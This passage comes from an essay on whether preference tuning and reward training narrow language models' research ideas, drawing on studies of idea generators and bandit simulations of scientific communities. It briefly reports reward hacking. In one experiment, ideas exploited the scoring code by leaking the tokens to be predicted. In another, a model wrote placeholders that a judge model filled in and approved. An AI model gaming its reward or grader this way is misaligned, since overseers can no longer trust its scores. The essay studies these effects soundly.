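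However, the file drawer explains only why humans and models both propose few null hypotheses, not why models propose fewer. The human hypotheses in the comparison came from preprints, which have mostly been through the same filter, and a model that reproduced the scientific literature faithfully would propose null hypotheses about as often as the literature contains them. Bao and colleagues suggest that models compress their training data and lose rare forms of reasoning. Preference tuning could have the same effect if raters find "A affects B" more interesting than "A does not affect B". Or preprints may contain more null hypotheses than the journal articles and web pages that models mostly learn from. Measuring the rate in a base model would help to decide between these explanations.

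#### Identical prompts

In all four studies, the models received the same material and usually the same instructions. In practice, fifty laboratories would each describe their own equipment, latest results and suspicions, and the answers would differ accordingly. The studies therefore probably overstate how similar the advice would be, except when many people ask a short general question.

How much the instructions matter depends on the measure. Changing the framework while keeping the same language models raised the distance from the seed papers from 0.265 to 0.382, most of the way to the human figure, but raised breadth only from 0.541 to 0.570. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar with metaphors. Asking for startling or unusual ones reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but did not clearly increase the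 number of different ideas.

#### One model against many authors

A set of 11,683 human papers reflects the habits of thousands of people, while 11,683 proposals from one model reflect only that model's habits. A single chemist's collected proposals might look as narrow as a model's, because she also has favourite questions and methods. A fair test would compare one model with one scientist, or many models with many scientists.

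This objection weakens the comparison with individuals, but even as a group the models show less variety than humans. In Chen and colleagues' data, each of the nine models used the bridging motivation in at least 47.1 per cent of its proposals, so any mixture of the nine would too. Even if the rest of the mixture were spread evenly over the other six motivations, its entropy would be at most 0.84, below the human 0.926. A community therefore could not reproduce the human variety of motivations with these nine models from five developers, however it divided its questions among them.

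The objection is stronger once we consider how proposals differ from publications. A model's proposal is a first draft, while a published study has survived experiments, arguments with colleagues and peer review, all of which can turn a bland first idea into a specific one. None of these comparisons shows what scientists would write if they had to produce a first draft from the same few abstracts.

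### An experiment that would separate the causes

The essential step is to collect hypotheses from versions of one model saved after each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues did this for other tasks with the released versions of Olmo 3, so this step would need no new training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) measures variety with two suitable tasks. In HypoBench, a model receives a dataset and proposes a hypothesis that might explain it, and in PreScience, it receives a set of earlier papers and writes the title and abstract of a future one.

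A base model may not follow instructions, so every version of the model would have to continue the same text, such as a paper's abstract, a few examples from other papers and the heading "Hypotheses for further work". The papers should be more recent than the pretraining data, so that no version could recall what scientists did next.

Embeddings alone wouldn't be enough to score the answers. Another model could first restate them all in one style, as in the study by Tang and Yang. Scientists in the field could then judge the hypotheses without knowing their sources, counting two as the same if one experiment would test both, and marking which were worth testing. The main result would be the number of different hypotheses worth testing in, say, fifty attempts, with null hypotheses counted separately.

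Comparing training stages shows when the range of hypotheses narrows, but each stage also introduces new data. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, the researchers would make three copies of a model after supervised fine-tuning. The first would go through DPO on pairs of hypotheses that scientists had ranked. The second would only learn to imitate the preferred hypothesis in each pair. The third would go through DPO on the same pairs, but with the "preferred" and "rejected" labels assigned at random. If the second copy narrowed as much as the first, the content of the examples would explain the narrowing. If the third did, the cause would be the training procedure itself, perhaps through the squeezing effect, and the scientists' preferences would matter little.

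The other explanations need their own comparisons. Comparing base models from several developers would show whether they favour the same hypotheses before any post-training. Some of the models should receive varied prompts, like those that laboratories with different equipment and results would write. A group of scientists should also write hypotheses from the same material as the models, so that answers from ten people could be compared with ten answers from one model and with one answer from each of ten models.

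The human group would need supervision. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing service, but dropped the results because they suspected language models had written most of them.

| Main cause | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| Shared pretraining text | Base models from different developers already favour the same hypotheses, and later stages change little |
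| Unpublished negative results | Null hypotheses are already rare in base models, and become more common after further pretraining on records of failed experiments |
| Imitating narrow examples | Variety falls during supervised fine-tuning, and falls less when the examples come from many sources |
| Preference tuning | Variety falls further during DPO on the scientists' rankings, and falls less in the two control copies |
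| Identical prompts | Scientists with the same material also overlap, and varied prompts spread the models out |
| One model against many authors | Ten answers from one scientist are about as alike as ten from one model, and ten models together vary as much as ten scientists |

Several of these results could occur at once. The table also allows for a result that would complicate both sides' arguments, where base models mostly propose the same materials but occasionally name neglected ones, and tuning removes those rare mentions. Average similarity would barely change, so the experiment would need enough samples to detect a hypothesis that a base model proposes only once in a hundred attempts.

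## What happens when models are trained to produce better research ideas

Ordinary preference tuning rewards answers of every kind, most of them unrelated to science. Some researchers have instead trained models on research ideas, using experiments, citations or published papers to judge the ideas. They mostly report that the average idea improved, but a laboratory that tests many ideas cares more about how good the best one is.

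### Why the best idea matters more than the average

Suppose every idea has a quality score, and that a model's ideas follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any two ideas have correlation ρ, because they share assumptions. For example, fifty ways of adding an element to LLZO will all fail together if nobody can mass-produce garnets. The quality of idea i is then

qᵢ = μ + σ√ρ · z + σ√(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

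where z is the luck that all the ideas share and eᵢ is the luck of one idea, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared luck moves every idea up or down equally and averages zero, so it drops out of the expected best:

expected best = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) · m

Here m is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

The table compares a narrow generator, with mean 60 and spread 2, to a wide one with mean 55 and spread 10. The narrow generator's ideas are uncorrelated.

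| Ideas tested | Narrow | Wide, uncorrelated | Wide, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 61.7 | 63.5 | 57.7 |
| 10 | 63.1 | 70.4 | 59.9 |
| 50 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |

A laboratory should use the narrow generator if it tests one idea, and the wide one if it tests three or more and they don't all fail for the same reason.

This assumes that the laboratory tests every idea. A chemist who can run only one experiment has to choose one of the fifty ideas before testing any. If the chemist's judgment has a correlation of r with true quality, the expected quality of the chosen idea is μ + rσm (for uncorrelated ideas). With fifty ideas, the wide generator is then better only if r is above about 0.28. So variety is worth little to someone who can neither test many ideas nor judge them well.

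### Rewarding ideas that work

A computer can test some AI research ideas in under half an hour. For *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this automatically. They cite earlier studies by some of the same researchers in which models' ideas looked convincing but did badly when people carried them out.

In their system, a language model turns a written idea into changes to an existing program. It makes ten attempts in parallel and can revise each one twice. A computing cluster then runs the altered program and returns its score. There were two tasks:

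- **Pretraining.** Train a language model with 124 million parameters as well as possible in 25 minutes. The score is 1 divided by the model's prediction error.
- **Post-training.** Improve a reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score is the trained model's accuracy on separate problems, which was 48.0 per cent with the original algorithm.

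Ideas that failed to run scored 0. The researchers locked the scoring code because during development some ideas had let the small model see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

Si and colleagues then used these scores as rewards to train Qwen3-30B to propose ideas. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the post-training task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the pretraining task. But the best score in each round fluctuated without clearly improving on either task.

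Meanwhile, the ideas became much more alike. In the first round of the pretraining task, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of the same two: replacing one standard normalisation step with another, and averaging the model's parameters during training. By the last round, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning before each answer also got shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run, and Si and colleagues suspect that these ideas were more complicated.

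Much of the rise in the average could be because more ideas ran. The original pretraining program scores about 0.307. If every idea that ran had also scored 0.307, the averages would imply that 63 per cent of ideas ran at the start and 80 per cent at the end.

The scoring also gave the model little reason to take risks. The best pretraining program that Si and colleagues found by any method scores about 0.318. An idea that good would have to run more than 96 per cent of the time to match the average score of a harmless change that always runs and improves nothing. On the post-training task, an idea that reached the best accuracy found, 69.4 per cent, would have to run only 69 per cent of the time. The best score didn't rise on that task either, so the penalty for failure is probably not the whole explanation.

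*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this experiment as a test case, asking models which research direction should come next. Claude Opus 4.5 chose changing the learning objective. GPT-OSS 120B chose building a system that can carry out more complex ideas, which the test counts as correct. Si and colleagues list both as possible improvements. With a more reliable system, complex ideas would no longer score badly because the system failed to carry them out, but training to maximise the average score would still favour repeating whichever idea scores best.

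The researchers also tried penalising ideas that shared words with those of the previous round, although shared words are a weak measure of repetition. The penalty kept the similarity between rounds steady, but the scores were not markedly better than in the main run, and the researchers stopped early.

#### Searching without retraining

Evolutionary search did improve the best result. This method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and shows it earlier ideas with their scores. At first, half of the new ideas combine successful ones, and half have to be completely different from those shown. The share of completely different ideas shrinks over later rounds.

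On the post-training task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4 per cent this way, compared with 48.0 per cent for the original algorithm. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8 per cent. When Claude proposed fifty ideas without any feedback, the best reached 60.4 per cent, but the search tried more than fifty ideas. The comparison on the pretraining task was fairer because both methods tried the same number of ideas, and there GPT-5 did better with search than with independent sampling.

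Search had limits too. Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas. Its best pretraining program cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. The experiment doesn't show that search is generally better than reinforcement learning, because Si and colleagues used stronger models for search than for reinforcement learning. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same model.

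#### Narrowing without preferences

This experiment rewarded measured results rather than anyone's preferences, so optimisation alone can narrow a model's ideas. However, Qwen3-30B had already been through post-training, and 40 per cent of its ideas were on two themes at the start.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar effect in mathematics, where models rewarded only for correct answers converge on a few solutions and neglect other valid ones. As training goes on, the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct can fall. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also attributes this loss of variety to maximising average reward. If that is right, replacing human raters with laboratory experiments would make the reward more accurate but wouldn't necessarily preserve variety.

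### Rewarding ideas that might be cited

In most sciences, researchers can't test hundreds of ideas in an afternoon, so they have looked for rewards that don't require testing each idea. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and around the same time, with one paper in each pair clearly more cited than the other. They then trained "judge" models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best judge was right on 82.7 per cent of test pairs, compared with 81.6 per cent for GPT-5.4.

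A smaller judge then supplied the rewards for training an idea generator. The generator read a paper and proposed eight follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. An idea that narrowly beats the other seven therefore earns the same reward as one that is far better than them.

After training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its starting model in 81.5 per cent of comparisons, and the smaller generator's did so in 76.5 per cent. Three language models picked the winners by majority vote, judging which idea would get more citations, as the judge had done during training. When the generator was trained with a judge that had not learned from citation data, the larger generator still won 73.0 per cent of comparisons. Since 50 per cent would mean no improvement, the citation data account for only about a quarter of the larger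 generator's gain.

Tong and colleagues did not report how varied the ideas were. They compared one idea per paper from each model, which measures typical quality but not the quality of the best of fifty ideas. Their KL penalty was also very weak (β = 0.001), so under the formula for the optimum, the model's ideas could lose almost all their variety. They leave recognizing "distinctive and diverse research ideas" to future work.

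Citations may also favour crowded topics. A paper on LLZO has more potential readers to cite it than an equally good paper on a neglected material. Matching papers by field doesn't remove this advantage when both materials belong to the same field. But Tong and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy still improved on pairs with closely matched topics, so the judges learned more than which topics are popular. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first.

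### Rewarding ideas that scientists like

In a survey by Bao and colleagues, 6,749 preprint authors scored models' hypotheses about their own research for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt each one.

Scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended most on how probable they thought it was. When they rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to adopt it rose by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They would therefore give up only about 0.4 points of probability to gain one point of novelty. The preference for probable ideas was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments cost more in those two fields.

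Scientists also favoured ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues report a coefficient of 1.28 for similarity, which can't be compared directly with the smaller coefficients for other factors because similarity is measured on a different scale. Raising the cosine similarity by 0.2 would add about 0.26 points of willingness, slightly less than the effect of a one-point increase in rated probability. The scientists had already finished their own studies when they gave these ratings, so they may have had evidence for the ideas they recognised. The analysis adjusts for how probable they considered each idea, which removes some of the influence of that evidence but perhaps not all of it.

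A model trained on these judgments would tend to propose cautious ideas. Whether it would also make a whole field more uniform depends on how developers used the ratings. If each scientist had a personal model that returned ideas like their own, scientists' ideas could remain different from one another. A single model trained on everybody's ratings would favour ideas close to what many scientists already think.

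Bao and colleagues trained a reward model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. It predicts novelty, feasibility and probability separately, so a developer could give novelty more weight than the scientists did. It also takes the scientist's own ideas as input, so its scores are partly specific to that scientist. For pairs of biology hypotheses, it predicted which one a scientist would rate higher 69 per cent of the time for novelty, 62 per cent for feasibility and 67 per cent for probability. The best existing reward models were close to chance. For comparison, conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61 per cent of the time, though judging a whole paper is a different task.

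They tested the reward model only as a judge. They don't report training an idea generator on it, so there are no results on whether doing so would increase or reduce the variety of ideas.

Their survey also gives a rough measure of how well AI can choose among ideas today. When language models rated the same hypotheses, their ratings did not correlate above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. Even if the scientists' ratings were a perfect guide to quality, a laboratory that used a judge with a correlation of 0.35 to pick one of fifty ideas could expect a quality of 62.9 from the wide generator and 61.6 from the narrow one. The wide generator's advantage would shrink from 13 points to 1.3.

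### Rewarding ideas that match published papers

Models can also be trained to reproduce the ideas in good papers. *Sparks of Science* did this with two Llama models, using about 5,500 problems and solutions from machine-learning conferences. It measured how well the models' ideas matched those of experts, and used the average distance between the ideas' embeddings to measure how distinct they were.

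| | Match with experts, before | After | Distinctness, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.278 | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.605 | 0.673 | 0.715 | 0.629 |

Both models' answers moved closer to the experts' and became less varied, which *Sparks of Science* describes as a possible trade-off. The drop in distinctness is modest, and part of it may be stylistic, because the training examples all followed the same format. The two models began at different levels of distinctness and ended at almost the same one, as one would expect if the examples largely determine how varied the answers are.

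The automated judges' finding that fine-tuning reduced novelty is uncertain. One of the researchers compared 20 pairs without knowing their sources and found the second model's ideas more novel after fine-tuning in 19 of them. This comparison is not conclusive either, because it used only one rater and 20 pairs.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to pursue a similar goal. The model received a research question from an accepted paper and earned a reward only if a judge model decided that its idea matched the paper's own method. With early versions of the judge, the model learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ...". The judge, which could see the paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and approved the answer. The researchers then replaced the single judge with several models that debated each idea. On 177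 expert-labelled examples, the share of approvals that were correct rose from 85 to 100 per cent.

Salimi and colleagues report that their trained model outperformed other systems on novelty, feasibility and effectiveness. But even a perfect judge of this kind rewards only the approach that the paper took to each question. If the paper solved a conductivity problem by adding aluminium to a garnet, a proposal to use a neglected material would get no reward, even if that material would have worked better.

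## Why a community can gain from members who are wrong

A chemist who insists on a neglected material is usually wrong. Premise 4 is that a field with a few such chemists discovers more than one where everyone works on the most likely candidate. Philosophers of science have examined this idea by simulating communities of scientists. One of these philosophers, Kevin Zollman, started from a real mistake in medicine.

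### How ulcer research dropped a correct theory

From 1875, some researchers suspected that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, while others blamed stomach acid. Both theories had some support. Several people had seen bacteria in stomachs before 1900, and antacids had relieved ulcer symptoms since 1915. In 1954, a prominent gastroenterologist called Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination.

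Palmer had used a stain that hardly shows the bacterium responsible for ulcers. A silver stain would have revealed it, but researchers mostly used silver on nerve tissue, so his choice was normal. Nearly everybody gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, reportedly with success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005.

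Most of the researchers who gave up on bacteria had behaved sensibly, since they had one large study against the idea and scattered reports for it. But once hardly anyone was looking for bacteria, there was little chance of discovering that Palmer was wrong.

### The bandit model

In 2010 Zollman published a simulation of this kind of situation, based on an earlier model from economics. The simulation uses a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In the simulation, the machines represent two theories, and a payout represents a successful application of one.

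Each simulated scientist, or agent, has a belief about each theory's success rate in the form of a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β work like counts of past successes and failures. The expected success rate is α/(α + β). After n trials with s successes, α becomes α + s and β becomes β + n − s. Every agent starts with random values of α and β between 0 and 4, so agents disagree at first and a single batch of results can change their minds.

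In each round, an agent picks the theory it expects to succeed more often and tries it 1,000 times. It then updates its beliefs using its own results and those of its neighbours in a network. The two theories' true success rates are 0.5 and 0.499. The community succeeds if every agent is using the better theory after 10,000 rounds.

The agents report honestly and update correctly, but they are short-sighted, because they never test the theory that looks worse just to learn more about it. Zollman thought this realistic, because scientists earn grants and promotions for current successes and each would rather leave the exploring to others.

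### Three rounds by hand

Suppose that a garnet recipe produces a working battery cell in 50 per cent of attempts and a recipe with a neglected material does so in 60 per cent, but nobody knows these rates. Three invented chemists, Ada, Ben and Cora, each make ten attempts per round and tell one another everything. Each fraction in the table is α/(α + β).

| | Garnet, before | Neglected, before | Round one | Garnet, after | Neglected, after |
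|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 | Neglected: 3 of 10 work | 7/14 = 0.50 | 11/25 = 0.44 |
| Ben | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/4 = 0.50 | Garnet: 5 of 10 work | 8/15 = 0.53 | 10/24 = 0.42 |
| Cora | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | Neglected: 5 of 10 work | 7/14 = 0.50 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

Only 8 of the 20 attempts with the neglected material worked. Twelve would have been typical, but a result of 8 or fewer happens about 6 per cent of the time. All three chemists now expect the garnet to work more often, so they all test it in round two.

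Suppose 15 of their 30 garnet attempts work in round two, and 15 of 30 again in round three. Ada's estimate for the garnet is then 37/74, which is still 0.50. Her estimate for the neglected material stays at 0.44, because nobody has produced new evidence about it. She would go back to it after round four only if 8 or fewer of the next 30 garnet attempts worked, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent. The more garnet results there are, the less one bad round changes her estimate.

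Now suppose that Ada and Cora never talk to each other, though both talk to Ben. After the same first round, Cora knows only about her own attempts with the neglected material. She estimates its success rate at 7/13, or 0.54, and keeps using it. If 7 of her ten attempts work in round two and 6 of ten in round three, while half the garnet attempts work, Ben's estimates after round three are 23/44 (0.52) for the neglected material and 28/55 (0.51) for the garnet, so he switches to the neglected material. Ada switches two rounds later if 6 of Ben's ten attempts work in each of those rounds.

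Cora persisted because she hadn't heard about Ada's failures, not because she reasoned better than the others. She would have wasted her time if the neglected material had been worse. Her confidence wasn't justified by everything the group had observed. She was therefore a mistaken agent, one whose beliefs or updating are worse than the evidence warrants, even though her belief was closer to the truth than anyone else's.

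### Diversity that lasts long enough

Zollman's simulations followed the same pattern. He compared a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results, with a cycle, where each agent sees only two neighbours' results, and a wheel, which is a cycle with an added central agent whose results everyone sees. The cycle reached the right answer most often and the complete network least often. When he tried every possible network of up to six agents, those with more connections reached it less often on average.

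He then gave the agents extreme priors by drawing α and β from a range of up to 7,000 instead of 4. An agent that starts with thousands of imaginary results hardly changes its beliefs after seeing 1,000 real ones. With the most extreme priors, the complete network did best, because agents stuck to their theories long enough to test them and also saw all the evidence. The cycle now did worse, because its members often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

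Limited communication and extreme priors each helped the community, but together they prevented agreement. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning that its members pursue different approaches long enough to test them properly and then come to agree. He suggested that if ulcer researchers had been both poorly informed and dogmatic, they might still be arguing about whether acid causes ulcers.

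### Different ways of being mistaken

An agent with an extreme prior updates correctly on evidence but starts out too confident. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) illustrates how much the starting counts, α and β, matter. If both are 2, three failures in a row lower the expected success rate from 0.5 to 0.286. If both are 500, the same three failures lower it only to 0.499. Extreme priors helped in Zollman's model because he drew them at random, so the agents were overconfident about different theories.

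A stubborn agent may have accurate beliefs but not act on them. It switches only when the alternative looks better by some margin, perhaps because switching is expensive. Agents can also make errors when they copy each other. A chemist who tries to adopt a colleague's recipe but gets one temperature wrong tests something nobody had planned to test. Boroomand and Smaldino studied both stubbornness and copying error in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving* (2022), using a landscape model, in which a solution consists of many choices that affect one another. Stubbornness improved the group's final solution, and so did copying error, even when agents failed to copy as many as half of a solution's elements.

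With confirmation bias, the agent filters evidence according to what it already believes. In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, an agent works out the probability λ that it would have given to a neighbour's result beforehand, and accepts the result with probability

p = λᵗ

where t is the agent's intolerance. If t is 0, the agent accepts everything. A result with λ = 0.05 has a 22 per cent chance of acceptance at t = 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance at t = 1. Agents always accept their own results.

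Groups with more of this bias agreed on the better theory more often but took longer, sometimes much longer. The bias kept agents testing a theory after others would have dropped it.

Part of the benefit may have come from agents accepting fewer reports. With 1,000 trials, no exact number of successes is very probable beforehand. An agent that considers every success rate equally likely gives each possible result a probability of 1/1,001, so at t = 1 it ignores 99.9 per cent of its neighbours' reports, whatever they contain. But Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version in which acceptance depended on how strongly the agent already favoured the theory that the report supported. More bias again led to more correct agreement, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the first formula.

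The bias was harmful in a stronger form, where agents discarded every result whose probability fell below a fixed cut-off. Groups then split into camps that could no longer persuade each other, almost always when the cut-off was strict, and fewer agents ended up with true beliefs. The soft form worked because every agent always had some chance of taking any result into account.

### A general principle, with exceptions

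In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024), Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue that these mechanisms all work because anything that keeps a group's solutions varied for longer improves the solution it finally agrees on, though the group takes longer to agree. They found this pattern in several families of models, including bandits, landscapes and simulations of biological evolution. The mechanisms they list also include larger teams, occasional rather than constant contact, and mild distrust between groups.

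Their summary seems to misdescribe one detail of Zollman's model. They call the priors that helped "more uncertain", but those priors had large values of α and β, which make an agent more certain. The agents' beliefs were harder to change, so their disagreement lasted.

The principle depends on the models' assumptions that the problem is well defined, that it is too hard for individuals to solve alone, that everyone can agree which of two solutions is better, and that everyone shares what they know. Electrolyte research is too hard for individual chemists to do alone, but they may disagree about which electrolyte is better because some care more about conductivity and others about cost. The benefits of the mechanisms also don't simply add up. Smaldino and colleagues note that when one mechanism already keeps a group varied, an efficient network can be better than a sparse one.

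Experiments with people have given mixed results. In one game, players combined ingredients into medicines, and the best medicines required discoveries from different lines of work. No fully connected group made them, but more than half of the partly connected groups did. But in a larger experiment by Mason and Watts, fully connected groups did best on complex problems. People in those groups kept trying different things even though they could see everyone else's results. A later study found that players noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it.

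People may therefore need less isolation than simulated agents do, because they supply some of the variety themselves. This variety would protect a field less well if its members all took their ideas from the same language model. Experiments can't easily test this in whole fields because, as Zollman (2025) points out, a laboratory could perhaps rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people, but hardly among ten thousand.

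### How often does less communication help?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that this benefit does not arise very often. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, they reran an earlier, simpler version of Zollman's model, in which agents know that theory A succeeds half the time but not whether theory B is slightly better or slightly worse. They varied the gap between the theories, the number of trials per round and the size of the community, running each setting at least 10,000 times.

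With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below 2 percentage points when the gap between the theories was 0.01, and disappeared at gaps of 0.025 or more. Larger communities also gained less from the cycle. With 100 agents and the original gap of 0.001, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle reached it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

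Misleading results become rarer as the evidence improves. The success rate in 1,000 trials typically differs from the true rate by about 1.6 percentage points. In Zollman's simulations, the theories' true success rates differ by only about 0.1 points, so an unlucky batch of trials can easily make the worse theory look better. When the gap is 2.5 points, which is larger than the typical error, few communities settle on the wrong theory.

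Ada, Ben and Cora have a fairly hard problem by this measure. An estimate from ten attempts misses the true rate by about 16 points, and their materials differ by 10 points. The ratio of error to gap is the same with 1,000 trials and a gap of 1 point, where ten agents gained less than 2 percentage points from the sparser network. A group of three chemists would gain more than a group of ten, but a whole field would gain little from talking less, even though the numbers in this example favor the argument.

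Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better ways to handle hard problems than keeping good data from people. For example, scientists could demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or keep exploring after one theory looks better than the others. They accept that good science needs transient diversity of beliefs, which they found in all the models they discuss. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing five influences on a community's accuracy, including its size and the strength of its members' prior beliefs. Reducing contact is only one way to avoid settling too early, and greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

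The objection therefore applies mainly to limited communication, whereas premise 4 is about the range of theories that scientists try. The simpler model depends on that range. Each agent starts with a random belief and has a 50 per cent chance of favouring theory B, so the chance that none of ten agents tries B is only 1 in 1,024. If none did, the simulation would end there, because results from A provide no evidence about B. If B is much better than A, agents can recognise this easily, but only after one of them has tested B.

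### Does anybody have to be wrong?

A false belief helps a community only if it leads somebody to run a worthwhile test that others would have skipped, and the others then learn the result. Most mistakes don't help. Palmer's choice of stain was also an individual error, and it set his field back by decades. A chemist who contaminates samples, or who is overconfident about the garnet that everybody else is already testing, adds nothing useful.

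Laboratories with accurate beliefs sometimes leave such tests undone. Suppose a neglected material has a 2 per cent chance of working, a test costs 1 unit, and success would be worth 10 units to each of fifty laboratories. Each laboratory's expected gain is 0.2 units, so none has a self-interested reason to pay for the test. The expected gain for all fifty is 10 units, so the test is worth running for the field as a whole. A laboratory that wrongly puts the chance at 20 per cent expects a gain of 2 units and runs the test.

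But a funder could get the same result by paying for the test, or the fifty laboratories could take turns running it, and nobody would have to believe anything false. The best strategies for a single gambler, which mostly play the machine that seems better and occasionally try the other, don't require false beliefs either.

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, reviewed the mechanisms from the simulations and asked which ones real institutions could and should use. They favour funding bodies that give most of their money to promising work and reserve some for the rest. Long grants could protect laboratories that study unfashionable theories, and lotteries could help when experts disagree about what is promising. Scientists who take on unlikely projects should get some compensation for the risk, since they are less likely to make a discovery.

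Wu and O'Connor reject most of the other mechanisms. Slowing down communication would hold back useful results as well as misleading ones. They make an exception for temporary separation, as when four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope produced images of a black hole independently before comparing them. Encouraging confirmation bias would be risky because communities can polarise, and stubborn scientists may damage public trust. In another simulation, a dominant group ignored results from a marginalised group, which learned more accurately because it saw everybody's evidence. Nobody would recommend creating that injustice, so Wu and O'Connor propose paying more attention to marginalised researchers' work instead.

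Some tests should not happen even if a community would learn from them. Medical ethics requires doctors to be uncertain which treatment is better before they enrol patients in a trial, so a therapy that almost no one believes in may go untested. Prolonged disagreement also does harm outside science. Tobacco companies, for example, funded research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

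This weakens the case for having mistaken scientists more than it weakens the case for varied research. When no institution keeps research varied, scientists who are wrong can do so, but not reliably.

### Scientists who keep two theories in mind

Perhaps one scientist could hold rival theories without being wrong about either. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated "pluralist" agents that assign a probability to each of two theories and keep a separate set of beliefs under each. "Monist" agents have one set of beliefs about what they will observe and cannot represent a choice between theories.

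The older of the two theories says that a burning substance releases phlogiston and should lose mass, while the newer one says that it takes up oxygen and should gain mass. The simulated evidence showed a loss of mass for 80 rounds, then a gain. The pluralists were uncertain for a time before switching to the oxygen theory.

In another experiment, 4 of 24 pluralists saw the new evidence clearly and the other 20 saw only a faint version of it. The 20 came to favour the oxygen theory within the 600 rounds when agents told one another which theory they favoured, but not when agents shared only what they expected to observe under each theory. This suggests that an AI model that summarises what each electrolyte theory predicts, without reporting which one the evidence favours, could fail to change a poorly informed laboratory's view.

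Hallgren and colleagues say they have not shown that pluralism improves discovery. Their agents don't choose experiments, and both theories remain available throughout, so nothing is lost when agents stop favouring one. Zollman's agents also had beliefs about both theories, but they still got stuck because they tested only the one they preferred. A language model that can describe ten electrolytes fairly may therefore help a field little if it recommends the same one to every laboratory.

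### From simulated scientists to language models

None of these bandit models includes an AI adviser, though Fazelpour and colleagues added one to a landscape model. The connection to preference tuning runs through the chance that somebody tries an unpopular theory. If each of N researchers tries it independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten researchers each independently have a probability of 0.05 of testing a hypothesis, the chance that at least one of them tests it is 40 per cent. If consulting a tuned model lowers each researcher's probability to 0.005, the chance falls to 5 per cent. These probabilities are the invented ones from the example of the fifty laboratories, since nobody has measured how much preference tuning changes the hypotheses that scientists test.

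In the simpler bandit model, the community's chance of discovering that theory B is better can't be higher than the chance that somebody tries it. When B is much better, the two chances should be nearly equal, because one enthusiast's results are usually enough to convince everyone. So if a discovery is easy to recognise but nobody has looked for it, a fall from 40 to 5 per cent in the chance that somebody tries would be a serious loss.

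The loss is smaller if researchers can consult the model again. If the ten do so every year and each answer is an independent sample, somebody would try the theory after two and a half years on average at the higher probability and about 20 years at the lower one. The tuned model would then delay the discovery rather than prevent it, but one attempt may not be enough. If the field needs twenty batches of results to recognise the better material, getting them would take 40 years on average at the higher probability and 400 at the lower one. A stubborn chemist who worked only on this theory could produce them in 20 years.

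This use of the models assumes that tuning changes which theories people try, and not only which ones an AI model mentions first. Scientists who already had their own reasons to test a neglected material might ignore the AI's advice. It also assumes that the tests are honest and that others hear the results. A mistaken agent helps its colleagues by producing evidence that can correct its mistake, but a company that reports only favourable trials does not. Rosenstock and colleagues note that in simulations with agents like that company, better-connected communities do better because honest results can reach more people.

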